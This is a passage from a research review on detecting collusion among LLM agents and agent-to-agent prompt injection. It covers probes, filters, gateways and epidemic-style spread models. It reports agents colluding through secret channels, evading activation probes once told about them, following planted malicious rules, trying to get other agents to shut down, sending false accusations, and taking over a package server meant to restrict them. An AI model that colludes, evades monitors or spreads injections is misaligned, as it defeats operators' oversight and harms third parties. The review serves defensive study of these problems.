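Agents' actions also don't always match their messages. Nakamura and colleagues found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions. A text monitor would flag these agents, but an outcome monitor would detect little wrong. Agents can also collude after conversations that look innocent, so Nakamura and colleagues argue that an auditor needs both kinds of evidence.

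Sometimes the rate of a single action is informative. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which players can challenge each other's moves. Some agents accepted a secret communication tool and, unprompted, used it to promise not to challenge each other. The colluders' challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307. A monitor that only counted challenges could probably have detected such a large drop if it had the earlier rate for comparison.

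Behavioural signals are weaker when honest agents sometimes take the same action as colluding ones. In the committee experiment of Mohsin and Rahman, honest members rarely voted for the colluders' option, so a rule that flagged such votes detected collusion almost perfectly. In a second task, boards decided whether to accept a flawed change to a program, and honest boards also approved some of these changes. The rule's AUROC was still 0.98, but it caught only 15% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

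### Teamwork, similar agents and collusion

Agents that cooperate legitimately, or that run on the same model, may also behave alike. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion in a way that helps to distinguish it from these cases. The members of a colluding group must have communicated, directly or through others, and must all take an action that harms someone outside the group. Observing each other's past actions counts as communication. Coordination is broader and requires neither communication nor harm.

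A stricter version of the definition also requires the communication to cause the harmful action. This matters for copies of one model, which may make the same choice without ever having been in contact. Rose and colleagues use the weaker version in practice because an investigator cannot always rerun events without the communication. When a rerun is possible, it is a good test of causation. If two agents keep submitting matching bids after the operator cuts the connection between them, the messages probably did not cause the match.

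Ghanem proposes a statistical test for cases in which nobody can rerun the agents. The monitor calculates how strongly each agent's behaviour is related to the outcomes, then repeats the calculation many times with the agents' identities shuffled. The result is

z = (actual value − average of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values

If five suppliers' agents run on the same model and react to the same market news, they will bid alike, but shuffling their names makes little difference, so z stays near zero. If two of them take turns winning, shuffling the names destroys the pattern. An actual value of 0.62, against a shuffled average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a z of 4.4.

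Differences between agents can also produce a high z without collusion. Two suppliers might take turns winning because one has a warehouse in the north and the other in the south. The investigator therefore needs to know about their costs and customers before concluding that they are colluding.

Ghanem's full design combines this test with four other signals:

- the mutual information between agents' outputs and the outcomes over repeated runs, which is zero if they are unrelated
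- shifts in the wording of messages
- the timing and rate of actions
- the order and arguments of tool calls

The design is for agents from several organisations, where no monitor can inspect the internals of all the models. It sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. Ghanem also derives a limit on what it can detect. If D is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, measured with natural logarithms, recall cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than √(D/2). This limit is looser than Cachin's but easier to calculate. When D is 0.005, recall can be at most 5 percentage points above the false-positive rate. If the monitor has access to only a quarter of the colluders' messages and the evidence from separate messages is additive, the maximum margin falls to 2.5 points.

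Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) also works without access to the models. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a combination of text-based tests applied over repeated runs to fixed groups of agents. According to Ghanem, the test environments contained no tools.

Other proposals represent the agents as a network. *GroupGuard* (2026) links agents by whether they support or question each other, looks for anomalies, probes the suspects with a honeypot (a trap that tempts them to reveal themselves), then isolates the colluders. *SentinelAgent* (2025) starts from a map of permitted contacts among agents and tools, and adds each message and tool call as it happens. A gateway could find a forbidden contact from metadata alone, but deciding whether one agent supports another requires reading its messages. SentinelAgent's links also include message text and the agents' reasoning. Jenkins's *Critical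 Mass* uses information theory to separate harmless joint behaviour from collusion, and tests the method in simulations. Operators have little evidence yet of how well these methods would work on real traffic.

### Hidden states in an auction

Some agents can communicate without text by passing one model's internal state directly into another model's input, which can be several times faster than writing and reading messages. A transcript of this exchange shows only the action that follows.

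*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for such exchanges in a simulated auction. An auctioneer announced an item and a base price, and the highest bidder won. Cartel members had instructions to keep bids low. In the attack, a fixed code replaced the internal state that one member would normally have sent to its partner. The researchers, not the agents, devised this scheme. They optimised the code to make the lowest bid more likely and told the partner to expect a private signal.

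The attack worked on three of the four models. It reduced revenue by 11 to 12 credits compared with independent bidding, and raised the share of cartel bids close to the base price by 56 to 63 percentage points. With the fourth model, Vicuna-7B, revenue hardly changed.

The monitor has three layers:

1. The anomaly layer checks whether the exchange is unusual. For each number in the hidden states, it calculates the distance from that number's average in harmless exchanges, in standard deviations. The score is the average of the squared distances.
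2. The influence layer checks whether the exchange changed the bid. It compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid with those from a matched run in which the signal was blocked or harmless. The score is the drop in the expected bid plus five times the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities. If the expected bid falls from 110 to 102 and the relative entropy is 0.4, the score is 8 + 2 = 10.
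3. The feature layer helps to explain the alarm. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features. The score rises if the network reconstructs the state badly, or if the state contains features that are rare or absent in harmless exchanges.

An exchange must pass each layer's threshold before the next layer counts. Kaur and colleagues set the thresholds using only harmless exchanges, so the monitor does not need examples of collusion.

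All three layers need access to the models. The anomaly and feature layers use hidden states, while the influence layer needs the receiver's probabilities for bids it did not make. A gateway could supply only the public bid, which the monitor links to the private exchange through a shared identifier.

| Mean AUROC | Anomaly layer | Influence layer | Feature layer | Three layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
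| Both agents use the same model | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.993 |
| The agents use different models | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.854 |

Different models represent information differently, so mixed pairs needed an adapter to translate one model's hidden states for the other. This may explain part of the drop. The collusive cases in the table also include cartels that communicated in public text, so the scores do not measure detection of hidden signals alone.

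The influence layer had an important advantage because every tested decision had a matched run. The operator of a live auction would have to create these runs by making the receiver decide again without the signal. Kaur and colleagues did not test the monitor without matched runs.

They also ran auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all based on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.917 to 1.000, with the lowest score in a setting that had only eight rows of test data. The influence layer scored 1.000 in every setting, while neither of the other layers exceeded 0.667, so the success at larger scale depended on the matched runs.

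With 100 bidders, the monitor inspected only 10 or 20 exchanges, although 9,900 ordered pairs of bidders were possible. These counts understate how much inspection monitoring would require, because the schedule contained only pairs of cartel members. An operator who did not know the members would have to inspect every pair that communicated, or find another way to narrow the search.

### Combining probes from several agents

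An activation probe gives each agent a score, but an operator has to decide whether a group is colluding. Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to compare ways of making that decision. It has three parts:

- Core contains 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and insurance. Two of four agents plan in a private channel to push through a chosen option. Each scenario also has a run with four honest agents.
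- Transfer contains six other kinds of task, including sabotage of code reviews, stock manipulation and biased news coverage.
- Stego is a blackjack game. One agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, in a code they agreed on privately beforehand.

Rose and colleagues trained their probes only on Core. They recorded activations from the middle layers of each model at the end of an agent's public messages, and fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents. The regression finds a direction in activation space, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along it.

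They then tried five ways of combining the results. Suppose the four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 3.1. Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6. The Asymmetry Probe feeds this difference into a classifier along with the scores' average, range and variance. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and gives a classifier their full activations. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

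The best test depends on how the collusion appears. The highest score captures most of the evidence when one agent stands out strongly, but comparing the pairs works better when two stand out slightly, although Deception Split assumes that the monitor knows how many colluders there are. Rose and colleagues note that no known test is best in every case, and their results support this.

| AUROC, worst to best of the five methods | Transfer | Stego |
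|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

On Core, the best methods reached 1.00 for every model. On the other parts, the worst figures matter as well as the best, because an operator would have to choose a method before knowing what kind of collusion to expect. On Transfer, for example, Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion in three of the six Transfer tasks, because it refused or failed every attempt.

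Stego is the most promising result for probes. Language-model judges could not tell the colluding games from the honest ones without examples of the signalling. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

At a 1% false-positive rate on Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion on Transfer and all of it on Stego. But Stego has only 20 honest games, too few to establish a 1% false-positive rate. Even with no false alarms in those games, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

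Larger groups made detection harder on Transfer. With eight agents instead of four, the best method scored between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the number of colluders. Scores on Stego stayed close to 1.00.

The methods transferred even less well to collusion that agents had not been instructed to carry out. Rose and colleagues reused a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault keeps them from sending enough information to check it properly. The agents sometimes approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. A judge found openly stated collusion in only 2 of 229 cases, and Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just made poor decisions.

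Mohsin and Rahman's own probe scored 0.50 on the openly collusive conversations that Shi and colleagues had published, although a word-count classifier did well on them. The two teams' results are compatible because they used different transcripts, but neither result supports relying on probes alone to find collusion that arises without instructions.

### Agents that refused to collude

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, whether or not an agent followed them. Rose and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by varying the wording of their scenarios, but they did not include agents that received the instructions and stayed honest.

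In 300 of Mohsin and Rahman's committee discussions, some agents received the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. Almost all of these agents then refused in the private channel.

A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated honestly in private. It flagged 19% of ordinary agents with no private role.

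The same weakness appeared in a classifier that used no text or activations, only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with only 0.54. A behavioural monitor that separates colluders from ordinary agents well may therefore be detecting only how agents with secret instructions write.

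Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, whose innocent examples included refusers, honest coordinators and other lookalikes. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 25% for the best text monitor. It also separated colluders from refusers perfectly.

To find out what this probe was detecting, they removed the instructions and private messages from each agent's context, then computed new activations for the same public messages. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In three repetitions with other models or with the code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instructions seem to have provided most but not all of the signal. Removing them also gave the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may have lowered the score.

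Another comparison avoids that difficulty. Some agents received the instructions to collude and did not refuse them, but never acted on them. The probe flagged 59% of discussions with these agents, 90% of those in which colluders acted, and 5% of those with agents that refused. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe mainly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not rejected.

Detecting such a goal is still useful when the monitor cannot see where it came from, for example after someone has hacked an agent or slipped an instruction into its input. An operator who can read every prompt needs this less, since the instructions are in the text. A live version of the alarm caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round that the instructions arrived.

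### What the colluders said in public

The probe's advantage over text monitors also depends on how little the colluders said. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's chosen option before the vote. As an upper limit for text monitors, Mohsin and Rahman built a reader that knew which option each member had supported in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

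This limits detection from stated positions, but not all text monitoring, since the best text monitor did better. It may have used tone, hedging or other clues that a record of positions leaves out. The result shows that a better reading of the arguments would add little, because so many colluders made no arguments.

Silent colluders were also less successful. Only 19% of successful attempts involved no colluder arguing for the option in public. The 57% may therefore overstate the loss for an operator who mainly wants to prevent bad decisions, though that operator would still want to know about failed attempts. The probe caught 77% of silent attempts.

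### Free choices and trained-in goals

Two further experiments are more favourable to probes. In one, every agent with a private role received the same instructions to collude, plus a sentence saying that the decision was its own. Some joined and others refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on these choices, so it could not rely on the presence of the instructions. On new scenarios, it separated agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. When they applied it to the original colluders and refusers with the instructions removed, it reached 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe.

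Activations therefore contain some information about an agent's decision. But the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. If one committee in a hundred were colluding, fewer than a third of the probe's alarms would be real. The worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that the probe responds partly to private agreement of any kind. Training it on more examples did not help.

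In the other experiment, no prompt mentioned collusion. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one version of the model on the replies of agents that had colluded, after removing those agents' instructions, and another on the replies of honest coordinators for comparison. In a pilot, agents fine-tuned on the colluding replies voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, while those fine-tuned on the honest replies never did.

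In a test covering only ten scenarios, the stronger probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the option. A probe can therefore detect more than a visible instruction, although it may partly respond to other traces that the training replies left in the model.

Despite its high AUROC, the probe raised too many false alarms to be ready for use. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the original experiment, it flagged every discussion with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honest version and 28% of those with the unmodified model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test, but caught only 14% of the discussions with the trained-in goal.

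The right threshold also differed between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the stronger probe between committees and code review, its AUROC stayed above 0.96 in both directions, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest traffic from the new task. This requires no examples of collusion, but the operator needs to be confident that the traffic is honest.

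Agents that know about a probe may be harder to catch. Mohsin and Rahman told every agent that a monitor was reading its activations, and recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, recall fell to 55%. False alarms almost disappeared because all the scores had moved down, and a new threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Agents trained to evade the probe, rather than just told to, might succeed more often.

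## Prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent

A prompt injection can spread because agents tend to trust text from other agents they work with. In the packaging job, the instruction for AI readers to recommend a supplier reaches the writing agent inside the research agent's price list, so it no longer looks like text from an outside website. If an agent saves the instruction in a shared memory file, the instruction can also affect agents that read the file days later.

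Lee and Tiwari (2024) were the first to demonstrate, in *Prompt Infection*, an injection that copies itself between agents inside one multi-agent system. Cohen and colleagues had shown a similar worm a few months earlier, but it travelled by email between assistants that each worked alone. Lee and Tiwari built chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read a document, email or web page that contained the injection, and the others refined its answer. When agents saw only part of the message history, an injection that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. A self-copying injection got further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw all the messages.

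Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The injection started in one agent and reached every agent in about five rounds in a town of 10, and in about eleven rounds in a town of 50. Agents recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, so an injection that scored low for importance died out after about three rounds. Operators may be able to slow an outbreak by controlling what agents remember, as well as by filtering their messages.

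### What a filter can look for

A prompt injection has to work on a model that has no prior agreement with the sender, so that model must be able to understand it as an instruction. A monitor that runs on a similar model can usually understand it too. Messages between colluding agents can be harder to monitor because the agents can agree on a code that nobody else understands.

Agents may reword the injection as they pass it on. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chains of up to five transfers on an isolated test network of agents running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When each agent wrote out the instruction itself, the copies became vaguer and less commanding, and 74% of transfers succeeded. When agents referred each other to a fixed copy stored elsewhere, 86% or 96% succeeded, depending on the kind of copy.

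Injected prompts that are copied word for word spread better than reworded ones, but they are easier to trace, since a gateway that has identified one copy can search for exact matches. Exact matching misses reworded copies, so the filter has to recognise their meaning. It has to check agents' downloads as well as their messages, because a message may contain only a reference to the prompt.

A filter can't detect prompt injection between agents just by recognising instructions, because agents routinely and legitimately instruct each other. A sentence addressed to an AI is out of place on a supplier's page but normal in a message from the planner. The filter must also check whether the instruction fits the job and whether the sender had the authority to give it.

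### When the spread dies out

Whether an injection keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. If each compromised agent passes the injection to k others and a share p of the transfers succeed, R is kp. A filter that stops a share s of the transfers that would otherwise succeed lowers R to kp(1 − s). The spread dies out if R is below 1, which requires

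s > 1 − 1/(kp)

Suppose each compromised agent sends the injection to three others, and each transfer succeeds 40% of the time. R is then 1.2, so the filter must stop more than one in six transfers to bring R below 1.

A filter that barely meets this condition can still allow large outbreaks. When R is below 1, an outbreak compromises 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. If the filter stops 20% of transfers, R is 0.96 and the average outbreak reaches 25 agents. If it stops half, R is 0.6 and the average is 2.5.

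Even with no filter, about 56% of outbreaks in this example would die out by chance, because the first few compromised agents may fail to compromise any others. An operator that has seen several injections die out therefore cannot conclude that its system is safe.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of calculation for OpenClaw. Their worm succeeded in 84% of trials against the most compliant of five models and in 40% against the most resistant. They assumed five contacts per agent in each round of interaction.

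| Contacts per compromised agent | Transfers that succeed | R without a filter | Share the filter must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 4.2 | 76% |
| 20 | 40% | 8.0 | 88% |

Resetting compromised agents helped less than might be expected. In their model, when operators reset 5% of compromised agents per round, at least 95% of all agents were compromised once the outbreak settled. Resetting half of them per round still left 37% to 58% of all agents compromised.

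The formula treats each transfer as a new chance for the filter to catch the injection. This is reasonable if agents reword the injection each time. If they pass on a fixed text, a filter that misses the first copy will probably miss the rest. A filter with 80% recall would then stop four injections out of five completely, and the fifth could spread as if there were no filter.

### Agents that refuse to pass it on

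How often an injection spreads also depends on whether agents recognise the attack. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to manipulate OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and their own computers. One researcher asked an agent to broadcast a supposed system update on a social network for agents. The update contained disguised instructions for its readers to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a different trick, in which the researcher claimed authority with fake administrator tags.

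In two other cases, an agent did pass on harmful content. It had agreed to write a set of rules with a researcher, who could still edit the document and added malicious ones. The agent followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and voluntarily shared the document with another agent. Later, a researcher posing as the agent's owner told it to warn everyone about a dangerous person, and it emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list.

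The agent may have been more likely to comply in these cases because the instructions seemed to come from its own rules and its owner. The false accusation would be hard for an injection filter to catch, since a warning about a person can be written without a command to an AI. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

Contact between agents sometimes helped the defence. One agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both, and the second agent, which had been complying, became more cautious.

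### Checks at the boundaries between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 attack routes on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Three routes started with the user's input, four with tool outputs and four with messages between agents. The other three manipulated the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. They tried 50 injections per route on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The results therefore overstate the risk for a typical model of that generation.

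At first, the agents had only written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, separately and together:

- a filter that checks every message entering or leaving an agent for the right format, excessive length and embedded instructions
- a cryptographic signature on each message, with a record of its origin and earlier contributors
- an anomaly detector that looks for unexpected recipients, volumes, content or sequences of messages
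- limits on which tools each agent can use

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Written instructions only | With filter | With signed provenance | With anomaly detector | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% | 43% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 2.8% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 28% | 22% | 18% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

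Paul and Nandy give a combined success rate of 4.2% with all the defences, although the rates in their own table average about 3.2%.

The filter was effective against attacks through tool outputs but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents, even though it checked those messages too. Paul and Nandy do not explain this. One possible reason is that an injected instruction from another agent looks like an ordinary request. The anomaly detector, which mostly monitors behaviour, was the best single defence against attacks on the orchestrator. These attacks send work to the wrong agents or keep a job from ending. The detector did little against attacks that followed the usual paths.

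The result for signed provenance is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy argue that attackers cannot use injected instructions to forge a valid signature, which would explain why the defence stops impostors. But a compromised agent can presumably sign its own messages, so a valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't establish that the instruction is safe. The record of earlier contributors may account for much of the defence's effect, but the experiment did not test it separately.

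The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate messages. If these errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 29% of jobs with 15 messages between agents. Delay was a smaller problem, since filtering took 12 milliseconds per message and signing took 3, adding 225 milliseconds to a job that otherwise lasted 4.8 seconds.

### Independent tests of filters

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared how 15 filters from various developers and two language models acting as judges handled tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for simulated tasks, without running an agent, to collect outputs that were certain to be harmless, then planted injections in the data and repeated the calls. The tasks came from AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat applications, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A third benchmark, BIPIA,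 hides injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Filter | AgentDojo: recall at 1% false positives | τ-bench: recall at 1% false positives | BIPIA: recall at 1% false positives | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 0.6% |
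| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 6.5% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

An operator who chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA texts and on most of the attack phrases that Liu used in τ-bench, though it saw those phrases in short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the injections with phrases from its training and 56% of those with new ones, so training on the phrases did not help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, did best on the two agent benchmarks, although its public training sources that Liu checked contained none of the tested attacks.

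This suggests that the same filters may not work between agents. Liu did not test delegation messages, which differ in form from tool outputs.

False alarms were more predictable than recall. Filters that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. One false alarm can stop a whole task, so the share of tasks blocked can be much higher than the share of outputs flagged. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

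If only one tool output in 1,000 contained an injection, even the best filter, with 82% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. Liu used only fixed, published attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a particular filter would probably get past it more often.

Installing a gateway does not by itself provide this protection. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used MCP gateways in their default configurations. Injections through tools or their surroundings succeeded in 16% to 61% of cases on average, depending on the type of gateway, the model and the agent software. Gateways that show an agent every available tool were more vulnerable than those that let it search for tools. The difference came almost entirely from malicious tool descriptions, which an agent that searches is less likely to read. The type of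 gateway made little difference when the hostile text was in the content that came back.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is failing at most tasks, including harmless ones. With GPT-5.1, one gateway let through 11% of these attacks, but agents using it completed 23% of their harmless tasks.

### Developers' own figures

Developers often report better results. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes a gateway defence that intercepted every attack in its developers' benchmark with no false alarms, although they warn that this does not guarantee robustness. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a model with 88% recall on English injections and a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds. The same model took 32.75 milliseconds with different server settings, so an operator would need to measure the delay on its own equipment.

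Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show how much such figures can depend on what counts as a false alarm. They audited CASCADE, their own filter for MCP traffic, which can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-positive rate was 11.7% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.5% if only blocked texts did. The lower figure leaves out most of the burden on human reviewers, because the filter referred 68.5% of the test texts to them. Most of the test texts were attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer referrals.

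A local language model added to review unclear cases handled about a third of the requests and took 2.5 seconds for each. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which would save human reviewers work. But if referrals already count as alarms, adding the model doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate.

The audit also found a flaw in the test data. About two thirds of the texts were in one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether a text was an attack, so a filter could have scored well by learning the wrappers.

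### Probes that respond to position and length

Activation probes can fail in a similar way. They are attractive as a first filter because they reuse numbers the agent's model already computes, and a slower check can then examine whatever they flag. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

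Kale and Vishwanath used six open models in AgentDojo to examine how such probes are usually tested. The innocent examples in these tests come from other moments in the attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length as well as content. A simple classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe could therefore pass these tests without recognising injections.

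To separate the two explanations, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an injection. After Kale and Vishwanath added examples of both kinds to the training data and used a slightly different classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%. Most of the improvement came from the added examples.

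If 1% of tool outputs contained attacks, the improved probe would send about 74,000 of every million outputs to the second check, compared with 315,000 for the standard probe. At one second per check, that would take about 21 hours of computing time instead of 88.

Those figures come from applications the probes had seen in training. In new applications, the improved probe flagged only 6% of the matching harmless moments, but at the default threshold it caught 58% of plain-text injections, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The improved probe did better with a threshold carried over from the training applications, where it flagged 1% of normal tool outputs. It then caught a median of 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, compared with 80% for the standard probe. The improved training data also reduced false alarms in a simple text filter, which a gateway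 could use without access to the model. That filter would need a new threshold for each application, because it caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, but only 38% with one carried over from training.

### Tracking sources and limiting actions

Provenance tracking records where each piece of text came from, so that the system can limit what text from an untrusted source may trigger. Unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise an attack, so the wording of the injection does not matter. In the packaging job, the price list would be labelled as coming from the supplier's website. The planner could quote prices from it, but the payment tool would block any order based on it until the manager approved.

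CaMeL is a design of this kind for AI agents. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) explains that CaMeL uses a separate program to control which steps an agent takes, so untrusted text cannot directly change the plan. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some indirect leaks remain possible. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a defence by Jamshidi and colleagues that combines signed tool descriptions, review by a language model and simple rules. This defence reduced task success from 93.5% to 78.4%.

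Labels are harder to maintain across a chain of agents. If the planner's model combines the manager's request with the supplier's text, nobody can reliably tell which source influenced which words. The safe rule is to label the whole message as untrusted, but after a few transfers nearly every message could carry that label, and agents could do very little without approval. A gateway can label text when it enters the system and record who sent each message, but it cannot track how a model used the text in between. If an outside agent reveals only its results, the operator would have to treat all of them as untrusted.

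Limits on actions work even without labels. Paul and Nandy stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool by restricting each agent to the tools for its role. The success rate of attacks through messages stayed at 31%, so the limits reduced what a compromised agent could do but did not prevent the compromise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely, whereas the strongest written warnings only reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%. None of the public configurations they examined had the controls enabled that would have broken the worm's cycle.

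Such limits would not stop the line on the supplier's page, because recommending a supplier is part of the writing agent's job. A filter might catch it, depending on its training. Sheltron, a small filter, caught 87% of BIPIA injections that change how an agent answers the user's own question, while a language-model judge whose prompt asked about unauthorised actions caught 1%. A source label would also help by showing the manager that the recommendation came from the supplier's own website.

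Source information can also make filters more accurate. When Liu labeled a text as a tool result instead of giving it a generic label, Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 86% to 4%. A gateway already has information on whether a message came from a tool or another agent.

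## What encrypted agent traffic still reveals

A gateway can filter or label messages only if the agents' encrypted connections end there. It then encrypts each message again before forwarding it. If messages stay encrypted from one agent to the other, the gateway can read only metadata.

### Decrypting gateways and end-to-end encryption

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) compared what network sensors record with and without a decrypting proxy, using a program that imitated agents calling tools through MCP. Without the proxy, the sensors recorded only metadata, although the way each connection opened showed that it came from a program, not a browser. With the proxy, the sensors could read whole tool calls, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

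An attacker who takes over such a proxy can also read all of this for every agent whose traffic passes through it. Requests to tools often carry access tokens, so the attacker may be able to use the agents' accounts as well. The attacker can also alter messages, such as by adding an injection to a tool result, and the agents may not notice unless the senders sign their messages. Machines that use the proxy have been set by their owners to trust certificates it issues, so anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate other websites to those machines.

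OpenAI's agents took over a package server that was supposed to limit what they could reach. A decrypting gateway would have been a more valuable target.

After decrypting the traffic, an operator would also need to add rules or filters made for agents' messages, because the rules in a standard intrusion detection system look for known malware. Sohail ran such a system with about 44,000 rules on the decrypted traffic, and no rule for malware or data theft matched. The test can't measure how often the system would miss an attack, because the simulated agents did nothing malicious and imitations of malware raised no useful alerts either.

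End-to-end encryption avoids having a single point where every message is readable. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) describes SLIM, which carries A2A messages so that the relays between two agents cannot read them. Any content filter then has to run on the agents' own machines. The relays still need to know where to deliver each message, so they can see which agents are in contact. Agents' names may reveal more, because many describe what the agent does. If a company's agent contacts a sanctions-screening agent, then a payment agent and then a contract-review agent, the company is probably arranging a deal abroad.

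A few companies are well placed to collect such metadata. Dangol looked up the hosts of 1,424 tool servers listed in the public MCP registry. Cloudflare fronted 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together fronted 75%. Each company can see who connects to the servers it fronts, but not everything else those visitors do. Dangol treats the percentages as indicative because the registry changes quickly.

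### How packets become features

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe how the size of an encrypted message relates to that of the original:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

Language models often stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as they generate it. An observer can then record a long series of packet sizes, and the time gaps between packets, for a single reply. The sizes depend on the words, and the gaps depend partly on how fast the model generates text.

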